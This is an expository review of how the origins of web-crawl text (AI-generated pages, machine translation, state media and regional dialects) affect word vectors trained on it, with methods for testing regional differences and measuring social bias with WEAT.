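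Centrality here means PageRank. The top tier has about 900 sites, including WordPress.org and the European Union's site. The bottom tier has 90% of all sites, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two least central tiers account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

This makes it harder to work out where authors are from, because small local sites are often the easiest to place. A caterer in Lagos might have a .ng address, describe her business on an "about" page and let ChatGPT write the text. Her domain and description would correctly indicate Nigeria, but the English would probably be closer to American, judging by the chatbot answers that Nayeem and Rafiei tested. Visokay and colleagues don't break their estimates down by country, so it isn't known whether this happens more in Nigeria than in the United States.

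Word vectors are trained word by word, so longer pages have more influence. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) reports an extreme case in the Slovak part of FineWeb2. One machine-generated content farm, a network of sites that mass-produces pages, supplied 5.3% of the documents but 12.3% of the words. In snapshot 2023-06, from early 2023, it supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents. A native speaker who labelled 19 of its pages without knowing their source judged 14 defective, compared with 2 of 25 pages drawn at random.

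The usual filters didn't catch the farm. Its text is recognisably Slovak and its pages aren't near-copies of one another, so 87% of them would pass even stricter filter settings. But all the farm's pages have addresses ending in firebaseapp.com or web.app, which belong to a Google hosting service. A researcher who kept only pages under Slovakia's .sk would have avoided the whole farm without using a detector.

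### Machine translation

Free machine translation has been online since 1997, long before chatbots. To estimate how much machine-translated text the web contains, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for sentences that appear in several languages. They started with a collection of sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots made between December 2017 and February 2020. Its makers had used software that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, whatever the language, and then paired sentences whose vectors were close. Thompson and colleagues joined these pairs into larger groups, so that English *hello*, Spanish *hola* and Portuguese *olá* form a single group, and ended up with 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

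In those snapshots, 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of distinct French sentences had at least one translation. These percentages include original sentences and human translations, so they are not estimates of how much of the text was machine-translated.

The evidence for machine translation is that translations get worse as a sentence appears in more languages. On an automatic quality scale, translations averaged 74.5 when a sentence appeared in two languages and 68.3 when it appeared in eight or more. Of the sentences with a translation, 57.1% appeared in at least three languages. In the ten languages with the least text, a translated sentence appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most.

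Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in languages that have little web text. This is plausible, but they had no total sentence counts for the 36 smallest languages in their study, so they couldn't calculate the fraction for those languages. Their figures may also be somewhat high, because Common Crawl's crawler follows links between the language versions of a site and the matching software is more likely to match machine translations than human ones.

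Small languages are more exposed to translated text because the same amount makes up a larger share of their web text. In an invented example, a company translates 500,000 English sentences into every language its software supports. The translations add 0.05% to a language with a billion sentences of original web text, but make up a third of the total in a language that started with a million. Removing duplicates doesn't help when each translation appears only once in its language.

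The choice of what to translate can also affect the attitudes reflected in word vectors. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic, and "conversation and opinion" made up 22.5% of sentences available in two languages and 40.1% of those available in eight or more. When Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of the widely translated opinion sentences, most came from low-effort articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work. The articles seemed to have been written originally in English, probably to earn advertising money. A Swahili vector for *work* could therefore partly reflect advice from English-language content farms. Thompson and colleagues did not train vectors, so they did not measure this expected effect.

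Translated pages are hardest to detect where detection would be most useful. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) includes tests in Swahili and Afrikaans, but only on output from the four translation systems that supplied the training examples. The web contains more than two decades of output from many other systems, and the tests don't measure how well a detector would recognise it.

The Slovak audit had a similar difficulty. An AI agent suspected that a group of 73,835 pages was machine-translated. The native speaker checked a sample of 14 pages and found 1 defective, but the labels recorded only whether a page was in Slovak and usable, so a fluent machine translation would have passed.

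In the smallest languages, human translators supply much of the text. *FineWeb2* reports that in 70% of its 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Vectors trained on a translated Bible would associate *king* and *servant* as the Bible does, regardless of what speakers of the language think today. But most of the 1,868 collections are too small to train useful vectors, since only 203 have at least 10,000 documents.

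### State media

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified publishers' countries fairly easily in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They took the outlets listed by State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments have over state and public media, and matched 1,183 web addresses against pages in FineWeb and FineWeb2. They collected 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About half are repeats from different snapshots, and removing them would leave 58 million.

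The collection includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, as well as outlets that a government controls, such as Russia's RT. In English, the two kinds together make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of pages in a snapshot. In some smaller languages they supply far more:

| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Controlled outlets as a share of state media |
|---|---|---|
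| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |

Even an independent broadcaster may be based far from its readers. Hausa is spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, but the BBC and Germany's Deutsche Welle both publish in it, so some Hausa text in web crawls probably has a British or German publisher and West African writers.

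Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The first jump came around 2016, when controlled outlets' pages more than doubled. Li and colleagues attribute the second, from late 2024, to independent publishers blocking crawlers. Independent publishers' page counts fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed much less. These figures use each outlet's 2025 rating for every year. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

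State media can mislead a study of national attitudes even when every page is assigned to the right country. Russian state-controlled outlets supplied 8.26 million of the English pages, largely aimed at foreigners. One of them wrote that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian state outlet wrote that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". Vectors trained on the Russian pages would place *Crimea* closer to *rejoined*. This would reflect the wording the outlets chose for readers abroad, which ordinary Russians may not use.

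The measured effects are on language models. Li and colleagues gave four models state-media articles to consult and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose articles the models were given, most strongly when the articles were in English. Li and colleagues also cite Waight and colleagues (2026), who found that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. The second result is closer to the case of word vectors, because the text changed what the models learned, but it doesn't show how much, if at all, such text changes the vectors.

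### What the date of the training text implies

A snapshot's date gives a rough idea of how much AI text it contains. The 2023 and 2025 figures below are calculated backward from Visokay and colleagues' growth rates.

| Snapshot | All pages | English-only pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| February 2023 | 2% | 3% |
| January 2025 | 11% | 16% |
| August 2026 | 24% | 33% |

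The GloVe vectors of 2014 and the fastText vectors trained on the May 2017 crawl predate generative AI, so chatbots can't have influenced them, but machine translation could have. Thompson and colleagues' snapshots start only seven months after the fastText crawl, so their warning about small languages probably also applies to the 157-language set.

The 2025 Dolma GloVe vectors were trained on less AI-written text than their release date suggests, because Dolma has no text from after 2023. Vectors trained on a 2026 web snapshot would be quite different, since up to a third of its English pages would reflect some of the word use of earlier language models.

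Bestvater and colleagues found direct evidence that word use on the web has changed. They counted words that AI models use especially often, such as *delve*, *landscape* and *pivotal*, on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The rate more than doubled, from 11.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26.0 in early 2026. The size of this increase depends heavily on the starting point, because two thirds of it came between the first and second halves of 2023, and the earliest figure covers pages from only the first months after the release.

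A model's favourite words can change more than its share of the text would suggest. Suppose models write a fifth of the words in a crawl and use *landscape* four times as often as people do. Half of all mentions of *landscape* then come from models. If models mostly write about the "digital landscape", the vector moves away from *hills* and towards *technology*, even though people use the word as they always have. (The proportions are invented.)

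Neither the Pew study nor the one by Visokay and colleagues measured social associations, such as how close a nationality is to words for crime. Visokay and colleagues expect future language models to write more like earlier ones, and word vectors will probably absorb some of the earlier models' associations too. AI text could strengthen stereotypes in the vectors, or weaken them, since developers train chatbots to avoid offensive stereotypes. If AI text contains fewer stereotypes than human text, vectors from a 2026 crawl would contain weaker stereotypes than those from 2017 even if people's attitudes had not changed.

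A researcher could test this by training vectors on one recent snapshot with and without the pages that a detector flags. But one detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages. Deleting the pages it flags would therefore remove more than a quarter of the human writing on mixed-language pages, and the two sets of vectors would differ partly for that reason.

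## Testing whether the text's origin changes the vectors

Tracing where pages come from matters for word vectors only if text from different places produces different vectors. There is good reason to expect this, because training pools everyone's sentences, and each region influences a word's vector according to how often its writers use the word.

### How pooling weights the regions

Suppose *football* occurs 900 times in the American text of a corpus and 100 times in the British text. In the American text, a word near *football* has a probability of 0.05 of being *helmet* and 0.001 of being *goalkeeper*. In the British text, the probabilities are 0.001 for *helmet* and 0.05 for *goalkeeper*. (All of these numbers are invented.) Pooling the two gives

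*helmet*: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0451

*goalkeeper*: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

With equal weights, both would come to 0.0255. In general, the pooled probability of finding *c* near *w* is

P(c | w) = Σ sᵣ · Pᵣ(c | w)

where the sum runs over the regions *r*, Pᵣ(c | w) is the probability in that region's text, and sᵣ is the region's share of all occurrences of *w*.

A region's share of a word's occurrences can be far from its share of the world's people or of the corpus. If a corpus is 90% American and 10% British, but British writers use *queue* ten times as often, British text supplies 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%, of the occurrences, so the vector for *queue* would mostly reflect British usage.

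Words for nationalities, by contrast, can come mostly from writers in other countries. AboutMe, the collection of websites' self-descriptions, has about 100 American sites for each Nigerian one. Even if a Nigerian site used the word *Nigerian* 50 times as often as an American site, the American sites would still supply two thirds of the mentions from the two countries. The vector for *Nigerian* would mostly reflect how Americans write about Nigerians.

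A minority's usage can still change a word's vector. In the *football* example, adding the British text makes *goalkeeper* almost six times as likely as in the American text alone, but makes *helmet* only about a tenth less likely. GloVe fits the logarithms of its counts, so the rise for *goalkeeper* affects the vector much more than the fall for *helmet*.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied words with several meanings, such as *tie*, in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They proved, under a simplified model of how text arises, that the vector of such a word is approximately the average of the vectors its senses would have had separately, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If American and British *football* count as two senses, and the American one occurs nine times as often, the vector trained on the pooled text is roughly nine parts American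 and one part British.

Researchers tested the theorem by merging pairs of unrelated words into made-up words, retraining the vectors and comparing the results with the predicted weighted averages. The cosine similarity between predicted and trained GloVe vectors was 0.91 with ten merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. A web crawl is probably more like the second case, since almost every word in it mixes the usage of several regions. The weighted average is therefore a useful but inexact guide.

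### A comparison of four regions

The formula doesn't show how much usage differs between regions. *Variation and Instability in Dialect-Based Embedding Spaces* (Dunn, 2023) measures this using separate vectors trained on a billion words of English from each of four regions. Half of each region's text came from web pages and half from tweets. The North American text came from the US and Canada, the European text from the UK and Ireland, the South Asian text from India and Pakistan, and the African text from Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda, Gabon and Mali.

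Dunn compared the two sets of vectors by each word's nearest neighbours. Comparing their numbers directly would be meaningless, because each training run can arrange the same relationships along different axes. For each of 16,812 words, he listed the 50 nearest words in each set and counted how many appeared on both lists. If five words appear on both lists for *queue*, its neighbour overlap is 5/50, or 10%.

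Training is also unstable, so the same text can produce somewhat different neighbours each time. To measure this, Dunn shuffled each region's text and retrained the vectors, five times in all. He kept the program, its settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the random starting values) the same. He then averaged the overlap across all ten pairs of the five sets of vectors. The table gives the average overlap, with the within-region figures on the diagonal.

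| | Europe | North America | Africa | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 74.1% | 26.8% | 19.7% | 21.5% |
| North America | | 74.0% | 20.3% | 22.0% |
| Africa | | | 71.5% | 20.7% |
| South Asia | | | | 72.8% |

Two sets of vectors trained on the same region's text share about 36 or 37 of a word's 50 neighbours, while sets trained on different regions' text share only 10 to 13. The overlap was similar with lists of 10 or 25 neighbours.

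Linguists call English from countries such as the US and the UK "inner-circle" and English from former colonies such as India and Nigeria "outer-circle". The two inner-circle regions overlap more than any other pair, but only by about five percentage points. African and South Asian English are no closer to each other than they are to North American English, so a single set of outer-circle vectors would combine two quite different kinds of text.

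The African sample is the least convincing of the four. In the web half of the sample, only 1 million words came from Kenya, while 100 million each came from Gabon and Mali, where schools and government have mainly used French. For years, anyone anywhere could register a free web address under Gabon's .ga or Mali's .ml, so much of this English may have come from elsewhere. That could be one reason for Africa's low overlap with the other regions.

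### Which words vary

The examples below compare North America with the other regions. The second column gives the overlap between trainings on the same North American text.

| Word | North America, retrained | Europe | Africa | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *posh* | 66% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| *queue* | 63% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| *justice* | 82% | 32% | 24% | 22% |
| *reminisce* | 79% | 42% | 2% | 39% |
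| *dictatorship* | 88% | 68% | 48% | 53% |
| *twelve* | 94% | 77% | 62% | 70% |

*Posh* has no neighbours in common between North American and European text, which Dunn attributes to the word having different senses in the two regions. He thinks *justice* has a similar sense in both, but that people in each region use it to refer to different things.

*Reminisce* is an odd case because its overlap with Europe and South Asia is about 40%, but its overlap with Africa is only 2%. This is probably because Reminisce is also the stage name of a Nigerian rapper, so the word's African neighbours may be musicians. If so, the difference comes from the rapper's name, not from the verb's meaning or how Africans feel about memories.

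To find out which kinds of word vary most, Dunn fitted a regression for each region. Names had 5 to 6 percentage points less overlap than the model would otherwise predict, and words about housing and travel had about 1 to 2 points less. Concrete words also varied more than abstract ones, with each extra point on a five-point scale of concreteness lowering the overlap by about 1.7 percentage points. He suggests this is because the things themselves differ, as with *cookie*.

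Function words such as *of* and *and* were the most stable, with 10 to 13 points more overlap, followed by adverbs. Words about the body had about 4 points more overlap, and words about science had 2 to 4 points more. Food words also had 2 to 3 points more, but most of them are concrete, and the effect of concreteness largely cancels out this difference.

Words for emotions and government, which studies of attitudes often use, were only one or two percentage points more stable than average, and the average overlap between regions was below 27%. Researchers therefore can't avoid regional variation by choosing words from more stable categories.

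### What the baseline leaves out

Dunn concludes that the regional differences far exceed instability. His figures support this, but they don't show that region caused the whole gap. His within-region pairs come from the same billion words in a different order, while his between-region pairs come from text written by different people on different sites. Two separate samples of North American text would also differ in writers and sites, but he didn't compare any such samples.

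| Comparison | What can lower the overlap | Overlap in Dunn's study |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, reshuffled | Instability of training | 71.5% to 74.1% |
| Separate samples from one region | Instability, and the choice of pages and writers | No measurement |
| Samples from two regions | Instability, the choice of pages and writers, and region | 19.7% to 26.8% |

An earlier study suggests that the missing figure could be well below 70%. Dunn, Li and Sastre (2022), in *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures*, trained vectors on separate million-word samples of Italian. The average overlap was 26% between two samples of tweets, 22% between two samples of web pages, and 17% between two samples of Wikipedia. These figures are about as low as the overlap between English from different continents, even though both samples in each pair came from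 the same source and were in the same language.

However, the samples were a thousand times smaller than the regional corpora, and small samples produce unstable vectors. The study also used lists of 10 neighbours for 1,000 common words. Neighbour lists from separate billion-word samples would overlap by more than 17% to 26%, but these results don't show how much more.

The same study shows how much shared text raises the overlap. In 17 languages, Dunn and colleagues compared vectors trained on 90 million words with vectors trained on 100 million words from the same corpus, so most of the text was the same. The average overlap was 57% for Wikipedia, 63% for web pages and 66% for tweets. *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020) also finds that vectors are consistently more alike when their training samples share more text. Identical text therefore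 gives the most favourable baseline possible.

The type of source matters too. With 100 million words of Finnish from each source, the overlap was 25% between web pages and tweets, 20% between web pages and Wikipedia, and 14% between tweets and Wikipedia. The regional study controls for this by using half web pages and half tweets for every region. But the web pages include shops, newspapers and forums, and one region's pages may include more shops than another's.

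Splitting each region's billion words into two halves and training vectors on each half would provide the missing control. Each website and Twitter account would have to go entirely into one half, so that no writer's habits appear in both. A researcher could then compare the overlap between halves from the same region with the overlap between halves from different regions. If the vectors from two North American halves had an overlap of 60%, most of the drop to about 27% would be regional, whereas an overlap of 30% would mean that region explains almost none of it. The first result seems more likely with this much text.

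Texts from different regions would still differ in topic after this test. Indians write more about cricket and Americans more about baseball, which changes the neighbours of *bat* even if everyone understands the word in the same way. Whether to correct for this depends on the purpose. A study of whether Indians and Americans mean different things by *justice* should compare texts on similar topics, but a study of whose lives are reflected in the vectors should keep the difference, because a lack of text about cricket is part of what it is trying to detect.

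### Evidence from separate samples

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) come close to providing the missing control in *MAPLE*, a study of language models. They trained a separate model on English news from each of four continents, with 41.9 billion tokens for each, then measured how well each model predicted 1,000 held-out articles per continent. The models consistently predicted articles from their own continent better than articles from elsewhere. Because the test articles were new to every model, this advantage can't come from reusing the training text.

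The result could still come from the newspapers and topics. The new articles may be from the same outlets as the training articles, with the same house style and the same politicians. The African articles focused more on one theme, development and society, than those from other continents did (76%, against 57% to 63%), and shared few named people, places and organisations with them. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained each model only once, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

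Place names and local events can make text look regional even where the dialect hardly varies. In *Language, Place, and Social Media*, Wong (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of six New Zealand cities' Reddit forums a set of comments came from. It scored 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would score about 0.17. Removing place names and similar terms with standard software lowered the score to 0.43, and also removing places on a long list of New Zealand place names lowered it to 0.38. The words that still identified Christchurch included *quake* and *rebuild*, because of the city's earthquakes.

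Wong also found a clear difference in meaning. In New Zealand, to *tramp* is to hike. In vectors trained on the New Zealand forums, the nearest neighbours of *tramp* include *hiking*, *kayaking* and *skiing*. In a widely used set that Google trained on news, they include *dipsomaniac* and *boozehound*. The Google set had about 500 times as much text and a different genre, so the forums of other countries make a fairer comparison:

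| Training text | Similarity of *tramp* and *hike* |
|---|---|
| New Zealand cities' forums | 0.56 |
| Forums of inner-circle countries, including New Zealand | 0.45 |
| Forums of outer-circle countries | 0.36 |
| Google News | 0.15 |

The order is what we would expect if local usage shapes the vectors. But the New Zealand corpus was smaller, with 201 million words against 500 million in each of the other two forum corpora, and Wong didn't repeat the training to see how much the similarities vary. The neighbours are better evidence than the exact similarities, since a list full of outdoor sports is unlikely to arise by chance.

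A forum's country is also an imperfect guide to where its writers are from. On the main New Zealand forum, *hike* and *math* become slightly more common relative to *tramp* and *maths* between midnight and six in the morning, when most New Zealanders are asleep. Wong takes this as a sign of users from abroad. Mixing in foreign writers normally makes two regions' vectors more alike, so this error would hide a real difference more often than it would create a false one.

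### A shared vector with regional offsets

Training each region separately wastes information, because most words mean much the same everywhere and a small region may have few examples of each. Kulkarni, Perozzi and Skiena (2015), in *Freshman or Fresher?*, used a method called GEODIST that trains all the regions together. Each word has one shared vector and a separate offset for each region:

vector of *w* in region *r* = shared vector of *w* + offset of *w* for region *r*

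The offsets start at zero. When the program processes a tweet containing *test*, it adjusts the word's shared vector and the offset for the tweet's country, such as India or America, to predict the surrounding words better. A word that people use the same way everywhere needs only small offsets. In Indian tweets, *test* often means a cricket match that lasts up to five days, so the Indian offset moves its vector towards those of cricket words.

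All the regional vectors come from one trained model, so a researcher can compare them directly, without comparing lists of neighbours. Kulkarni and colleagues measured how much a word differs between two regions as 1 minus the cosine similarity of its two regional vectors. They applied this measure to 30 million five-word phrases from American and British books, and to 11 million tweets from the US, the UK, India and Australia.

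Some distance between a word's two regional vectors will appear by chance, even when both regions use the word identically. To measure this, they shuffled the region labels among the texts, so that "India" and "US" became random mixtures, and trained the model again. Repeating this many times gave each word a null distribution, the range of distances to expect if region made no difference. A distance from the original labels that falls well outside that range is unlikely to be due to chance.

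| Word | Regions | Observed distance | Range with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *theatre* | US and UK (books) | 0.607 | 0.004 to 0.007 |
| *schedule* | US and UK (books) | 0.515 | 0.032 to 0.050 |
| *test* | US and India (tweets) | 0.572 | 0.030 to 0.061 |
| *ring* | US and India (tweets) | 0.718 | 0.054 to 0.093 |

The test also rules out words whose distance is above zero but within their range. In a comparison of New York with the whole US, the distance for *hand* was above zero but well within its range. The distance for *buffalo* was far outside its range, because New Yorkers often use the word to mean the city of Buffalo.

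This null test is better than reshuffling one region's text because the shuffled "regions" contain different texts, so it accounts for chance differences in which texts end up in each sample. However, shuffling individual tweets spreads each person's tweets across all the regions. In the real data, a prolific account's tweets stay in one region and can make it look unusual. The ranges in the table are therefore probably too narrow, though the distances are so large that wider ranges might not change the conclusion about these words.

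A significant distance can also have little to do with English. *Main* and *hum* differ strongly between American and Indian tweets because they are also the Hindi words for "I" and "we" written in the Latin alphabet. *Twins* differs in Minnesota because it is the name of a baseball team there. The null test correctly shows that these words appear in different contexts in different places, but a researcher has to read the texts to find out why.

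Kulkarni and colleagues applied the method to books from 1900 to 2005 and found that American and British usage had grown more alike. *Acts*, for example, was mainly a legal term in British books before the 1950s but later moved towards the American usage, as in *acts of vandalism*. An overlap from one decade therefore may not apply to text from another.

Language models can learn something similar if developers keep each page's address in the training text. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model with every article's web address and another without. In a small test of six phrases, with choices such as *quarterback* or *striker* after *football*, the first model's predictions changed depending on whether the address was American or British. The word that suited the country ranked 64th on average in its predictions and 201st in the other model's.

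### Learning senses before choosing regions

GEODIST needs a region label for every text before training. A researcher who begins with countries and later wants to compare US states must relabel the text and retrain. *DialectGram* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by learning the senses of each word first, without region labels. It uses the surrounding words to determine how many senses a word has, and gives each sense its own vector. For *flat*, it found one sense related to apartments and another related to level surfaces.

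Once the sense vectors are trained, the program assigns each use of *flat* in British tweets to a sense and counts the uses of each sense. If 70% are about apartments and 30% about surfaces (invented figures), the British vector is 0.7 times the apartment vector plus 0.3 times the surface vector. This is the weighted average that Arora and colleagues derived, except that the researcher now knows the separate sense vectors and can calculate a different average for each region. To compare states instead of countries, the researcher has to recount the uses but not retrain the vectors.

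Jiang and colleagues trained DialectGram on about 3.2 million British and American tweets. They tested it on a list of words, half of which have different meanings in the two countries according to Wikipedia. DialectGram classified 66.7% of the 171 test words correctly, compared with 64.3% for their own version of GEODIST, a difference of four words that could easily be chance. Both methods got about a third of the words wrong, and guessing would get half right, so neither is reliable enough to determine whether a particular word differs in meaning. GEODIST missed *pants*, for example, which means trousers in the US and underwear in the UK.

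DialectGram learns a word's senses first and counts them by country afterwards. This suits web crawls, where most pages can't be reliably matched to a country, because a researcher could learn the senses from the whole crawl and then count them only on pages of known origin. Arora and colleagues split already trained vectors into likely senses, separating the clothing, sporting and electrical uses of *tie*, but counting those senses by country still requires the original text.

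A program that looks for separate word senses has more trouble capturing attitudes than meanings. People in two countries may use *immigrant* in the same sense but with different feelings, and the program may group all of these uses together. Regional offsets are probably better for attitudes, since they can move a word's vector slightly without giving the word a new sense.

### Running a new test

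None of these studies separates the effect of region from the effects of both sampling and topic. A university group could do this with ordinary computers. Suppose the group wants to know whether American and Indian web pages produce different vectors for 20 words about work and family.

1. Choose the words and the measure before looking at any results. With a 1% risk of a false alarm per word, testing 1,000 words would produce about ten false alarms even if region made no difference.
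2. Match the text. Each country should supply the same number of words from the same years, with the same proportions of news, forums, shops and personal sites. Check a sample of pages by hand to see how many have the wrong country.
3. Split each country's text into two separate samples of equal size and similar mix. Keep all the pages from one website together, and remove articles that appear in more than one sample.
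4. Train several sets of vectors on each sample, changing the random seed and the order of the text each time. Use the same program and settings for every set.
5. Compare retrained vectors from one sample, then vectors from the two samples of one country, then vectors from different countries. The difference between the last two comparisons is the one that can be due to country.
6. Build a null distribution by shuffling the country labels among whole websites, within each type of site, and repeating the training and the comparison. If the real difference is larger than all of 99 shuffled ones, the chance of such a result without any effect of country is about 1%.
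7. Repeat the comparison without place names and other proper names, and again on pages about similar topics. Report these results next to the original ones, since readers may be interested in differences of topic as well as meaning.

Before training any vectors, the group can rank common words by frequency in each sample and compare the rankings, which takes little computation. Dunn and colleagues found that texts with more similar rankings also produced vectors with more overlap. With 100 million words per source, the correlation between the two measures averaged 0.94. But each language provided only three pairs of sources, and three points can correlate strongly by chance. The check can therefore reveal a badly matched sample, but it can't replace training the vectors.

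A hundred retrainings may be too many for a large corpus. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) describes GloVe-V, a faster method that estimates a margin of error for each similarity without repeated training. Its margins depend strongly on how often a word occurs, which is useful for rare words. But they can be too small for a word that occurs often but in only a few documents, because leaving out those documents would change its vector.

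For the question of origin, it is safer to use the bootstrap, which means drawing documents at random with replacement and retraining on each sample. *Word Embeddings* (2020) includes a version with 16 training runs per setting, which a small group could manage. With web text, the group should draw whole websites rather than single pages. If the result for *wife* depends on whether one large matrimonial site is in the Indian sample, the bootstrap will produce a wide margin of error, and the group shouldn't present the result as typical of Indian English.

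## Measuring social associations in crawl-trained vectors

Most claims about the attitudes in crawl-trained vectors come from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) or a close variant. The test checks whether one group of words, such as women's names, is closer than another group to a set of attribute words, such as words about family. Researchers usually run it on a finished file of vectors, such as GloVe's 840-billion-token set, and get a single score for all the writers whose text was pooled to train it.

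*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) presents WEAT as a counterpart to the Implicit Association Test, which measures how fast people sort words. If someone sorts faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, psychologists infer that the person associates pleasantness more with flowers than with insects. WEAT uses cosine similarities between word vectors instead of reaction times.

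### How WEAT works

The test needs four lists of words: two target sets, X and Y (here flowers and insects), and two attribute sets, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant words). Each target word *w* gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that the word is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two target sets:

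d = (mean score of X − mean score of Y) / standard deviation of the scores of all words in X and Y

With two words in each set and invented cosines, the scores might be:

| Word | *love* | *peace* | *filth* | *poison* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *rose* | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 |
| *tulip* | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 |
| *moth* | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.00 |
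| *wasp* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.05, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.112, so the effect size is 0.20/0.112, or 1.79 (the maximum is 2).

A large effect size means that the two sets separate cleanly, not that the associations are strong. If every cosine in the table were ten times smaller, the words would be nearly unrelated to the attributes, but the effect size would still be 1.79.

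The permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce the difference. It divides the same target words into two equal sets in every possible way, and the p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger difference than the real one. Four words can be divided into a first and a second pair in only six ways. The real division gives the largest difference of the six, but it would also rank first one time in six if the scores were random. Eight words in each set allow 12,870 divisions, so a result can be much more convincing.

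This test shuffles words but keeps the corpus fixed. A low p-value therefore shows that the two word lists differ in this set of vectors, but not that text by other writers would give the same result.

### Tests on GloVe's crawl vectors

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe's 840-billion-token Common Crawl set. They chose ready-made vectors to limit the number of decisions they had to make, and a large set because it would include uncommon names. The vectors reproduced each of these results from tests on people:

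| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant ones | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European-American names with pleasant words, African-American names with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
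| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Men with science, women with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The vector and human effects have the same direction, but their sizes shouldn't be compared. As Caliskan and colleagues point out, the "subjects" of WEAT are words, so 1.81 doesn't mean the vectors are more than twice as biased as people. The human figures also come from very different samples. The careers figure is based on 38,797 visitors to a demonstration website, and the science figure on 83 people in a laboratory study.

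Next, they compared the vectors with US statistics. For 50 occupations, they calculated how much closer each word was to words for women than to words for men, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all of those words. The result correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015. For 50 names that both men and women have, such as *Kelly* and *Leslie*, the correlation with the 1990 US census was 0.84.

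The vectors contain information about who does which job. But this is weak evidence that Americans wrote the text, because nurses are mostly women and carpenters mostly men in many countries. If another country's figures had a correlation of 0.95 with the US figures, vectors with a correlation of 0.90 with the US figures could have a correlation anywhere from 0.72 to 0.99 with the other country's, so they might fit that country better. Caliskan and colleagues used only US figures, so their results can't show whether the vectors fit the US better than other countries.

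Names could be more informative, since naming customs vary between countries. *Robin*, one of the 50, is mostly a woman's name in the United States and mostly a man's in Britain. A researcher could compare the vectors with name statistics from several English-speaking countries to see which fits best. But this would identify the people mentioned in the text rather than its writers, because British reporters write about Americans too. Caliskan and colleagues suggest a more direct comparison, using newspapers and other public language from towns or cities with different demographics.

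### Words for people and words for men

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, asked whether English text treats men as the default kind of person. They used the fastText vectors from the May 2017 crawl to compare 38 words for women and 36 for men with four lists of words about people in general. On all four lists, the words were closer on average to the words for men than to the words for women.

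| Study | Words about people | Entries | Difference in cosine | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General words, such as *person* and *humanity* | 30 | 0.017 | 0.47 |
| 2A | Common personality traits | 538 | 0.013 | 0.29 |
| 2B | Traits from research on gender stereotypes | 178 | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Verbs for what people do, such as *love* and *annoy* | 252 | 0.011 | 0.26 |

These effect sizes come from a different formula and aren't comparable with WEAT's. The differences are consistent but small, at less than 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

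Bailey and colleagues also found that words for women were closer to traits that raters considered typical of women than to traits typical of men, by 0.016 in study 2A. Words for men were about equally close to both, with a difference of only 0.003. WEAT would combine these differences into a single number, which would be the same if words for men and words for women had contributed equally. A WEAT score for gender therefore doesn't show whether the text stereotypes men, women or both.

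The main result also held in GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl and in vectors trained on biomedical papers and clinical notes. It didn't depend on the use of *he* to mean anyone, or on any other single word.

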